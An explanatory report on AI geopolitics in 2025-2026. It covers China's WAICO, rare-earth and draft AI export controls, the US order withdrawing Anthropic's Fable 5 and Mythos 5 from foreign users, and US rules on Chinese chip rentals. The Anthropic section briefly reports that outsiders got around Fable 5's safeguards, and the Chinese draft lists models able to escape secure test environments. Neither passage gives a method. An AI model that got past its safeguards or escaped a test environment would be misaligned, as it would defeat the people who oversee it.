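Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Nine more countries had joined by mid-August.

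SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 of WAICO's 38 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed at the start, and Iran and Vietnam joined later. Serbia, Belarus and Georgia are the European members. None of the 37 belongs to the EU or the G7, and only China has a frontier AI developer. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which have American chip deals, are not on the list. India did not join, according to Outlook Business's *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

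A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists three priorities: training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these involves inspecting companies or imposing rules on members, so joining demands little of a government. The matching service may matter most, because China is the obvious supplier.

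China could also use WAICO to organise votes at the UN, where the organisation's 38 members make up about a fifth of the membership. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects China to build a common position among them before UN negotiations. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

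The World AI Cooperation Organization has little record to judge so far. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to do so, and the organisation was still preparing to start full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful", but warns Europe against dismissing it now that Serbia has signed.

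### Rare earths and the borrowed American rules

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and chipmaking equipment. China does about 90 percent of the processing, a share in the range where Clayton and colleagues expect a supplier's power to rise steeply.

China first used this position on a large scale in April 2025, when it answered Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets made with them. The commerce ministry took its time over applications, and the delays were enough to cripple international supply without a ban, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy.

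On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by firms already under them. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced a more ambitious set of export controls than before, covering rare earths and battery materials. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the Chinese trade scholar Cui (2025), describes this sequence. A ministry spokesman gave the American rule as one reason for the controls and the diversion of controlled goods as another, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

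Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) notes that Chinese export controls would, for the first time, cover rare earth goods made abroad. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* had already found imitations of the American rules in earlier Chinese regulations, but those said only that the ministry "may" require licences, while the new measures did require them. Freshfields' *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies* and White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* show how closely the Chinese and American systems match.

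| Test | US export law | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled content in a foreign-made item | Usually more than 25% of its value | At least 0.1% of its value, for rare earths |
| Foreign item made with the country's technology | Covered by the foreign direct product rule | Covered if made with Chinese rare earth technology |
| Companies that listed firms own by half or more | Same restrictions as the owner | Same restrictions as the owner |

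A $1,000 Japanese magnet would therefore have needed Beijing's permission to be exported to a customer in Germany if it contained as little as $1 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths. The ministry would have denied applications for exports to foreign military users by default.

The October rules stopped very little trade, because China suspended them in early November, before most of their foreign reach was due to begin on 1 December. The suspension followed trade talks in Malaysia and a meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea. In exchange, among other things, Washington suspended its own 50 percent rule for a year. Allied governments had spent years asking Washington to soften the foreign reach of its rules, with modest results, while Beijing got one suspended within six weeks by threatening similar rules of its own.

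The truce is fragile. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* (2025) points out that the legal framework for the controls remains intact, so Beijing can restart them when it likes. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two leaders extended the truce by only two months. The White House was still working to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's April 2025 licensing requirements had stayed in force throughout the truce.

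The success also had a downside for Beijing. In 2025, every country that buys magnets learned how vulnerable it was to Chinese restrictions, and by December the United States was gathering partners into Pax Silica, partly to find minerals elsewhere. But a refinery takes years to build, and a threat this effective can work several times before one opens.

### The draft controls on AI

Since June 2026 Chinese officials had been talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the strongest future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue China has kept since 2001 of technologies that are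 banned from export or need a licence. Beijing has used the catalogue for bargaining before, adding algorithms to it in 2020 when Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business.

The banned list includes AI systems that are very good at writing malicious code or escaping from a secure test environment, models trained on data that the state classes as "core", and leading AI agents used in military or sensitive government work. The broader licence list covers chip design at 14 nanometres or finer, the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation systems for languages spoken in China.

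Frontier models are on the licence list as well. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, which could be performance, safety, training efficiency or how much people use it.

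The Biden administration used the first number in its rule on exporting model weights. No released Chinese model had reached it by late October, and the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth as much. The second test covers models that the first misses. Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build very large models that use only a small part of themselves for each task, which reduces the computing power needed for training. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The third test is so loose that almost any successful model could meet it.

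Most of what makes Chinese AI attractive abroad would be exempt from the proposed export controls or quickly licensed under them. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry promises "automatic licensing" for new open-source releases, which would let a company go ahead with an export once it had registered it, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services without a licence. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese provider that owns the servers could qualify for automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

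It is uncertain how automatic the licences will be. Colville notes that nobody has used them for technology before, and that for imported goods they usually take ten working days. It is also unclear which releases will need one. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster. The draft covers such tools as well as models, and DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that tops a popular usage ranking. Colville cannot tell whether DeepInfer would have needed a licence, and DeepSeek may not have known either.

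One part of the measure, which took effect at once, requires companies to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. This includes deals already under way and sales that put a Chinese owner of such technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects the requirement to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review later reversed the deal. Under the draft, moving to Singapore would no longer take a company outside Beijing's reach. This resembles the American practice of treating subsidiaries according to their parent company, wherever they are located.

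The commerce ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and other malicious users, and that it is not targeting any country. This is a convincing reason to list software that writes attack code, but it explains the rest of the list less well. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* objects that chip design and software for combining different makers' chips carry no risk of misuse, and that a safety rule would be unlikely to leave online access to the same models unrestricted. The article describes the draft as a way to slow or stop exports later. Colville also sees new leverage but thinks monitoring is the priority for now. Both readings allow that little changes at first. Foreign users still have some reason to worry about the next step, because the ministry had already used slow paperwork as a weapon in April 2025.

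### Influence that survives a download

Farrell and Newman's two uses of a hub, monitoring users and cutting them off, are both impossible once a foreign ministry has copied Kimi K3 onto its own computers. Moonshot cannot see the questions officials ask, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can stop the model from working. With an online service, every question passes through the provider's servers, and the provider can close the account. So the draft requires a licence for downloadable models, where this leverage is lost, but not for online services.

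China's open-weight models still serve Beijing by giving every other country a better alternative to American models. This limits what Washington can demand for access, even if those countries never deal with China again. China also keeps some influence over the models' users in four ways.

AI models become outdated within months, so an office that has built its software around a Chinese model will want the next version. Beijing could delay that update under the draft rules, but users who don't want to wait can switch to another open model, perhaps an American one such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

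*Hardware.* Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 35 of them just to store the model:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35

Many governments do not have 35 to spare, so they will rent a Chinese model from a cloud provider, which can then cut them off. The provider will sometimes be Chinese and sometimes be Amazon, which already offers models from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

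*Standards.* People who build on Qwen also adopt its formats and tools, and each new product makes these slightly more common. Beijing wants to turn this common use into formal standards. Xi has called for countries to align their technical standards, and the draft promises automatic licences to companies that share technology in international standards work.

Chinese developers train their models under strict domestic content rules, which shape the models' answers on subjects such as Taiwan. A skilled user can train this out, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. A ministry that wants a cheap program to summarise letters will probably not retrain the model, so the program will keep the effects of those rules.

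### The American reply

In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Distillation itself is legal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products, but breaking those terms is a less serious charge than theft.

The models alone don't show how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. Kimi K3 ranks just behind two Anthropic models, which could be the result of either distillation or strong independent development.

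If the accusation is right, American developers' spending is helping to produce the free Chinese models that weaken Washington's leverage. This is hard to stop because the questions can come from anywhere, even if a developer closes suspicious accounts, as Anthropic tried to do when it barred Chinese-owned companies. Chinese AI companies now face possible US sanctions, The Straits Times notes. Being placed on the Entity List would make it harder for a developer to buy American chips and software, but people could still download its models, because the list restricts exports to a company and not what the company gives away. Washington can keep Chinese models out of its own offices and the packages it promotes abroad, and it already excludes them from its AI exports programme.

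American policy towards third countries has been hesitant. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed its statement on AI opportunities against "duplicative initiatives". That phrase would cover WAICO, though the draft names neither WAICO nor China. By mid-August the department had not sent the letter. Some American companies would rather compete with Chinese models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower barriers to open models at home so that American ones can match them.

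Beijing responds that Washington is dividing the world. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade research society, told the state-run Global Times that the United States was "drawing a digital curtain", and Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should not stretch national security too far in AI. Three months later, his commerce ministry cited national security when it published its own list of AI technologies. Asked in September about sharing AI with China, Trump said that a country in the lead doesn't open up. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

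## The withdrawal of two US models from foreign users, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the two newest models of the American developer Anthropic, and within hours the company switched both models off for everyone. Most users regained access to the public model on 1 July, but allied governments had learned that the US government could withdraw a service their citizens were already using. They have been asking for assurances since then, with little success.

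### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public because its automated filters block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software.

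The next day, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had also found a way around the safeguards, and their report reached the government. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

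The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's older Claude models stayed available.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
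|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports that these were more than 100 American companies and institutions, which could also give their foreign staff access. The government let these approved users have the more dangerous model four days before it unblocked the public one.

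Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about any malicious activity it found, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine its most capable models before release, and to set aside computing power for this testing. Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if "circumstances change".

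### Why showing a model to a foreigner can count as an export

If an engineer in Seattle gives controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, American law treats this as an export to Brazil. Lawyers call it a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply if the colleague is an American citizen or permanent resident.

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and controls on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously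 supported a licence requirement for every foreigner, including Canadians and Germans.

The weakest step in the government's case is the claim that a company exports a model by letting someone use it. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The deemed-export rule also excludes software in the form that machines run, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, an answer from a model should not count as a release just because a rival might learn from it through distillation.

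Rozenshtein sees a better argument for the government in the law's definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might therefore qualify. But this argument would justify controls on only some answers, and the letter covered all use of the models. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

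Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the requirement a week later. The legal doubts did not protect foreign users in the meantime, because Anthropic complied within hours. A company that waits for a court ruling before complying risks heavy penalties.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute explains that people open an account with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality, and that they can disguise their location with widely available software. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American tourist in Paris.

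The shutdown also affected companies that used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier. American customers lost as much as foreign ones, which gave Washington a reason to end the ban quickly. If AI companies start checking passports, as many banks do, a future order could cut off foreigners alone and last longer.

### Two accounts of the reason

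The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. According to this account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

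Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). It said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. After two weeks of testing with the government and Amazon, it reported that several older or weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

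Anthropic ran those comparisons on its own product, so it had an interest in the result. But according to the company, the government's own testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Officials also restored the model after a fairly small repair. Both points suggest that the danger from this technique was limited.

The way around the safeguards is also a poor explanation for an order that targeted foreigners, since it would be just as dangerous in American hands. Mint reports another motive, that officials believed Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with ties to China. That would better explain why the order banned foreigners and why it covered a model that was never on public sale. Tech Policy Press cautions that a similar report, about a China-linked group, rests on a single source. A simpler possibility is that export controls,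 which can only restrict foreigners, were the only quick legal tool available.

Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. But the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was not only punishing Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the arrangement a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up what it described as voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new models. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used this supposedly voluntary system to shape the release of two of the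 most powerful models.

Several analysts conclude that American developers now effectively need a licence. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it settled that the government, not the companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) adds that officials reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it.

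US law does not require a licence to release a model, and the government withdrew the one requirement it had imposed. But the order of events supports the analysts' view. Anthropic turned down a request to pause and lost its two best products three days after launch. OpenAI received its request two weeks later and complied. Developers have good reason to treat a request as an instruction as long as Commerce can send another letter like the one of 12 June. This applies mainly to models with strong hacking abilities, since those are the ones officials have acted on.

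The system lacks most of what makes licensing predictable, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against arbitrary decisions. Foreign governments that cannot read the framework for models also don't know what to ask for. The Netherlands and Japan could win exemptions from American rules on chipmaking machines in 2024 because those rules were written down.

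### What allied governments said and what they got

Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada responded two days after the shutdown, saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He blamed nobody for the episode but said Canada would be wrong not to diversify.

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, with Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the guests. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials took the dangers of frontier AI seriously, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that American companies might lose value if access to their models could be cut off suddenly, and promised more money for French AI. ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU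 AI Cooperation into Focus* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, on a "mutual interest" in letting Europeans use the best models safely. Silicon Canals reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, joined Macron in asking what happens to an economy when a foreign government can switch off the AI it depends on.

The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved outsiders access to advanced American models. The National (2026) reported that partners could be countries or companies, and that one aim was to strengthen members' cyber defences against rivals such as China. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* observes that such a scheme would rank America's allies, giving some broad access, some limited access and others none.

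France then tried to set up a permanent G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two meetings on the plan, in September and October. The United States would not sign a joint statement with the other six members, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). An unnamed White House official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that ministers had agreed on 20 October to cooperate more closely and to consider common ways of assessing risk, but the document France published was its own summary, which not all the other members had approved. France planned to try again in December.

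Britain had more to lose than most countries, because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. Narayan added that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

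Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security the same month, with plans to compare testing methods and share sensitive reports, but neither can give the other access to an American model. Unusually, Washington made its June demands of Anthropic and asked nothing of Canada or France, so these allies had no concession to offer in return for access.

### What dependent states can do

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, published an analysis in August 2026 advising countries that host no frontier developer. They rule out competing with the leaders. One training run for the largest models will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, the centrepiece of its public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts.

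They recommend cheaper measures. Important organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, keep an open-weight model stored at home with enough chips to run it, and practise switching over. In practice, "different producing countries" means the United States and China, a combination many defence ministries would not accept. An American security memorandum of June 2026 also directs the government's own agencies to use diverse suppliers.

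Most of these measures would have done little in June 2026.

| Measure | Indicative cost | Likely use in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home running open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Small, because older Claude models still worked |
| Legal control over data and power to audit | Mainly legal work | None |
| Open models adapted to national languages | Under $10 million each | None |
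| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Some, in judging how serious the loss was |
| Guarantees of access from producing states | Diplomatic effort | Large, if the producer kept its word |

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses stopped mid-task when the models were withdrawn. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that European research institutions had built the models into their work. Neither source gives a figure for the losses, and both probably overstate how much anyone depended on models that had been on sale for three days. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, during which customers could go back to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or move to a competitor.

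A hypothetical calculation shows how much the case for a national fallback depends on a worse event. Suppose a country spends $100 million on computers that last four years, or $25 million a year. If it needed them only for a 19-day interruption each year, they would have to save it about $1.3 million on each of those days:

25,000,000 ÷ 19 ≈ 1,300,000

That is a lot to lose when last month's model is still available. Losing that much would be easy to justify if Washington cut off every American model, but no government has yet faced such a cutoff.

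The June order did more harm to cyber defence, where a slightly weaker model can be much less useful. In July British and American government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the task once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models. Defenders need the same skills to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call an older or open model "a floor, not parity", and urge governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends.

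The June withdrawal could be seen as an aberration that commercial pressure corrected within three weeks. AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. Their best precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis after that. The possibility of denial was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A frontier model is harder to replace in this way, because a navigation system works for many years and a model falls behind within months.

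Events since June support the objection in the case of ordinary users and the reply in the case of security agencies. The public got Fable 5 back quickly, and Washington has a strong commercial interest in keeping it available. Access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities stayed narrow. Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations, and three months later Mythos 5.1 was still unavailable to anyone outside the United States. Allies cannot close that gap with domestic computing capacity, and their attempts to negotiate access have so far brought no binding promise.

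## Chinese access to US chips, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, US officials could not agree on how much computing power to sell to China. The government stopped sales of AI chips to China, then resumed them and asked for a share of the proceeds. Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. In November 2026 the US government began to restrict these rentals too, with a rule that applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

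### Selling to a rival or denying it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that the United States benefits when Nvidia sells more chips in China. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips need more of them later, and Nvidia's sales there take sales from Huawei. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, good, cheap American supply keeps the customer's "outside option", its alternative to buying American, poor. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that most large Chinese technology companies still depend on Nvidia's CUDA software for training.

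Supporters of denying China US chips want to keep it behind in AI, even if US companies lose sales. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", because a big lead would let them slow down and deal with AI's dangers. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer, so there is always a case for tighter controls.

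US chip controls seem to have produced a smaller lead over China than the American advantage in compute would suggest. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the think tank IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. IFP attributes much of this narrow gap to distillation and wants tighter controls. A supporter of chip sales could use the same figures to argue that the controls cost American companies a great deal for a short lead.

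In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment set out the case for letting Chinese customers rent American chips in the cloud. The argument is that renting lets Washington see what those customers are doing, earns money for American companies and can be cut off later. But much of the renting was in Malaysia, and US officials have a much harder time seeing a Malaysian operator's customer records than Amazon's.

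### Sales to China, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged purchases of the H20, and in September China's internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

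On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. BIS's January 2026 rule implemented this with case-by-case review. According to Pillsbury, the rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which includes the H200 at about 15,800 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026).

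The US government's share rose to 25 percent and took the form of an import tariff. According to *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026), the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan must enter the country for required testing before they are exported, and the tariff presumably applies then.

The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the licensed H200 shipments as limited. By July 2026, Chinese developers also had to get around their own government's import controls. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports American allegations that Moonshot evaded both countries' rules. Beijing's reluctance is the main weakness in Huang's argument, because Beijing can refuse the chips for fear of dependence even when Chinese companies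 want them.

### Renting what they could not buy

For a year after the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's country caps, exporters were unsure whether they still needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that they did. By then, exporters had shipped an unknown number of chips, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

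Chinese companies could still rent US chips abroad. The US government says Moonshot bought some Blackwell systems and rented time on others in foreign clouds to train its models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, Moonshot used servers in Thailand to train Kimi K3. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. These signs don't show whether the chips were rented or smuggled.

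Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the dispute, is based in Singapore and runs data centres in Malaysia. Estimates of its Nvidia purchases range from $4.8 billion over two years to at least $7.5 billion. US officials suspect it of passing chips to China, which it denies, and the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

Some chips have reached China itself. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* reports that Bloomberg found two Chinese loan applications offering Blackwell systems in a Shanghai data centre as collateral. Moving a server to Shanghai without a licence was already illegal, but renting out the same server in Malaysia was often legal, or at least most of the industry thought so.

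### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody publishes a list of cloud tenants, so analysts rely on estimates. IFP estimates China's computing capacity by adding up chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign clouds. It estimates that rented capacity accounts for 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 22 percent, and expects it to reach 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, or 32 percent.

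ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it estimates a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The estimates rest partly on Epoch AI's tracking of individual data centres. Sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. Most of that was in Johor, where the added capacity was more than ten times the basic cap that the Biden rule would have set for all of Malaysia.

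These figures are less solid than they look. In April ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third, and it revised the number after building a new model, although renting had grown in the meantime. It had also checked its April total for China, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, by estimating demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and training, and concludes that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that about 20 percent of all Chinese chips are working at any moment:

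558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match depends on the assumed percentage. The article gives a range of 10 to 30 percent, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS published the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Critics had faulted Commerce for failing to act against Megaspeed.

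A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The limit is equivalent to 750 H100s or, by the same measure, about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s, which is fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. The 750 H100s would draw about a megawatt. Even running constantly at their rated speed, they would need about ten months to repeat the largest Chinese training runs known by October 2026. A tenant that stays under the limit can run a modest chatbot but can't keep up with frontier AI developers.

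The new rule regulates the chips and not their rental, so it avoids the old dispute over whether remote use of a computer counts as an export. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls" in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Fedasiuk calls it a major departure, because the department's lawyers decided in the 2000s that it lacked the power to license computing overseas.

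A second part of the rule covers all advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever their customers are. The requirements differ according to the buyer:

| Buyer | Requirement | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Local or other non-US company in the five countries | Licence | Case by case |
| US-headquartered company in the five countries | No licence, but the exporter reports monthly | – |
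| Pre-approved entities in the UAE | No licence | – |
| Other buyers in the UAE | Licence | Presumption of approval |
| Data centre anywhere that supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence | Case by case |
| Chinese companies buying chips, in China or abroad | Licence | Presumption of denial, except for H200-class chips |

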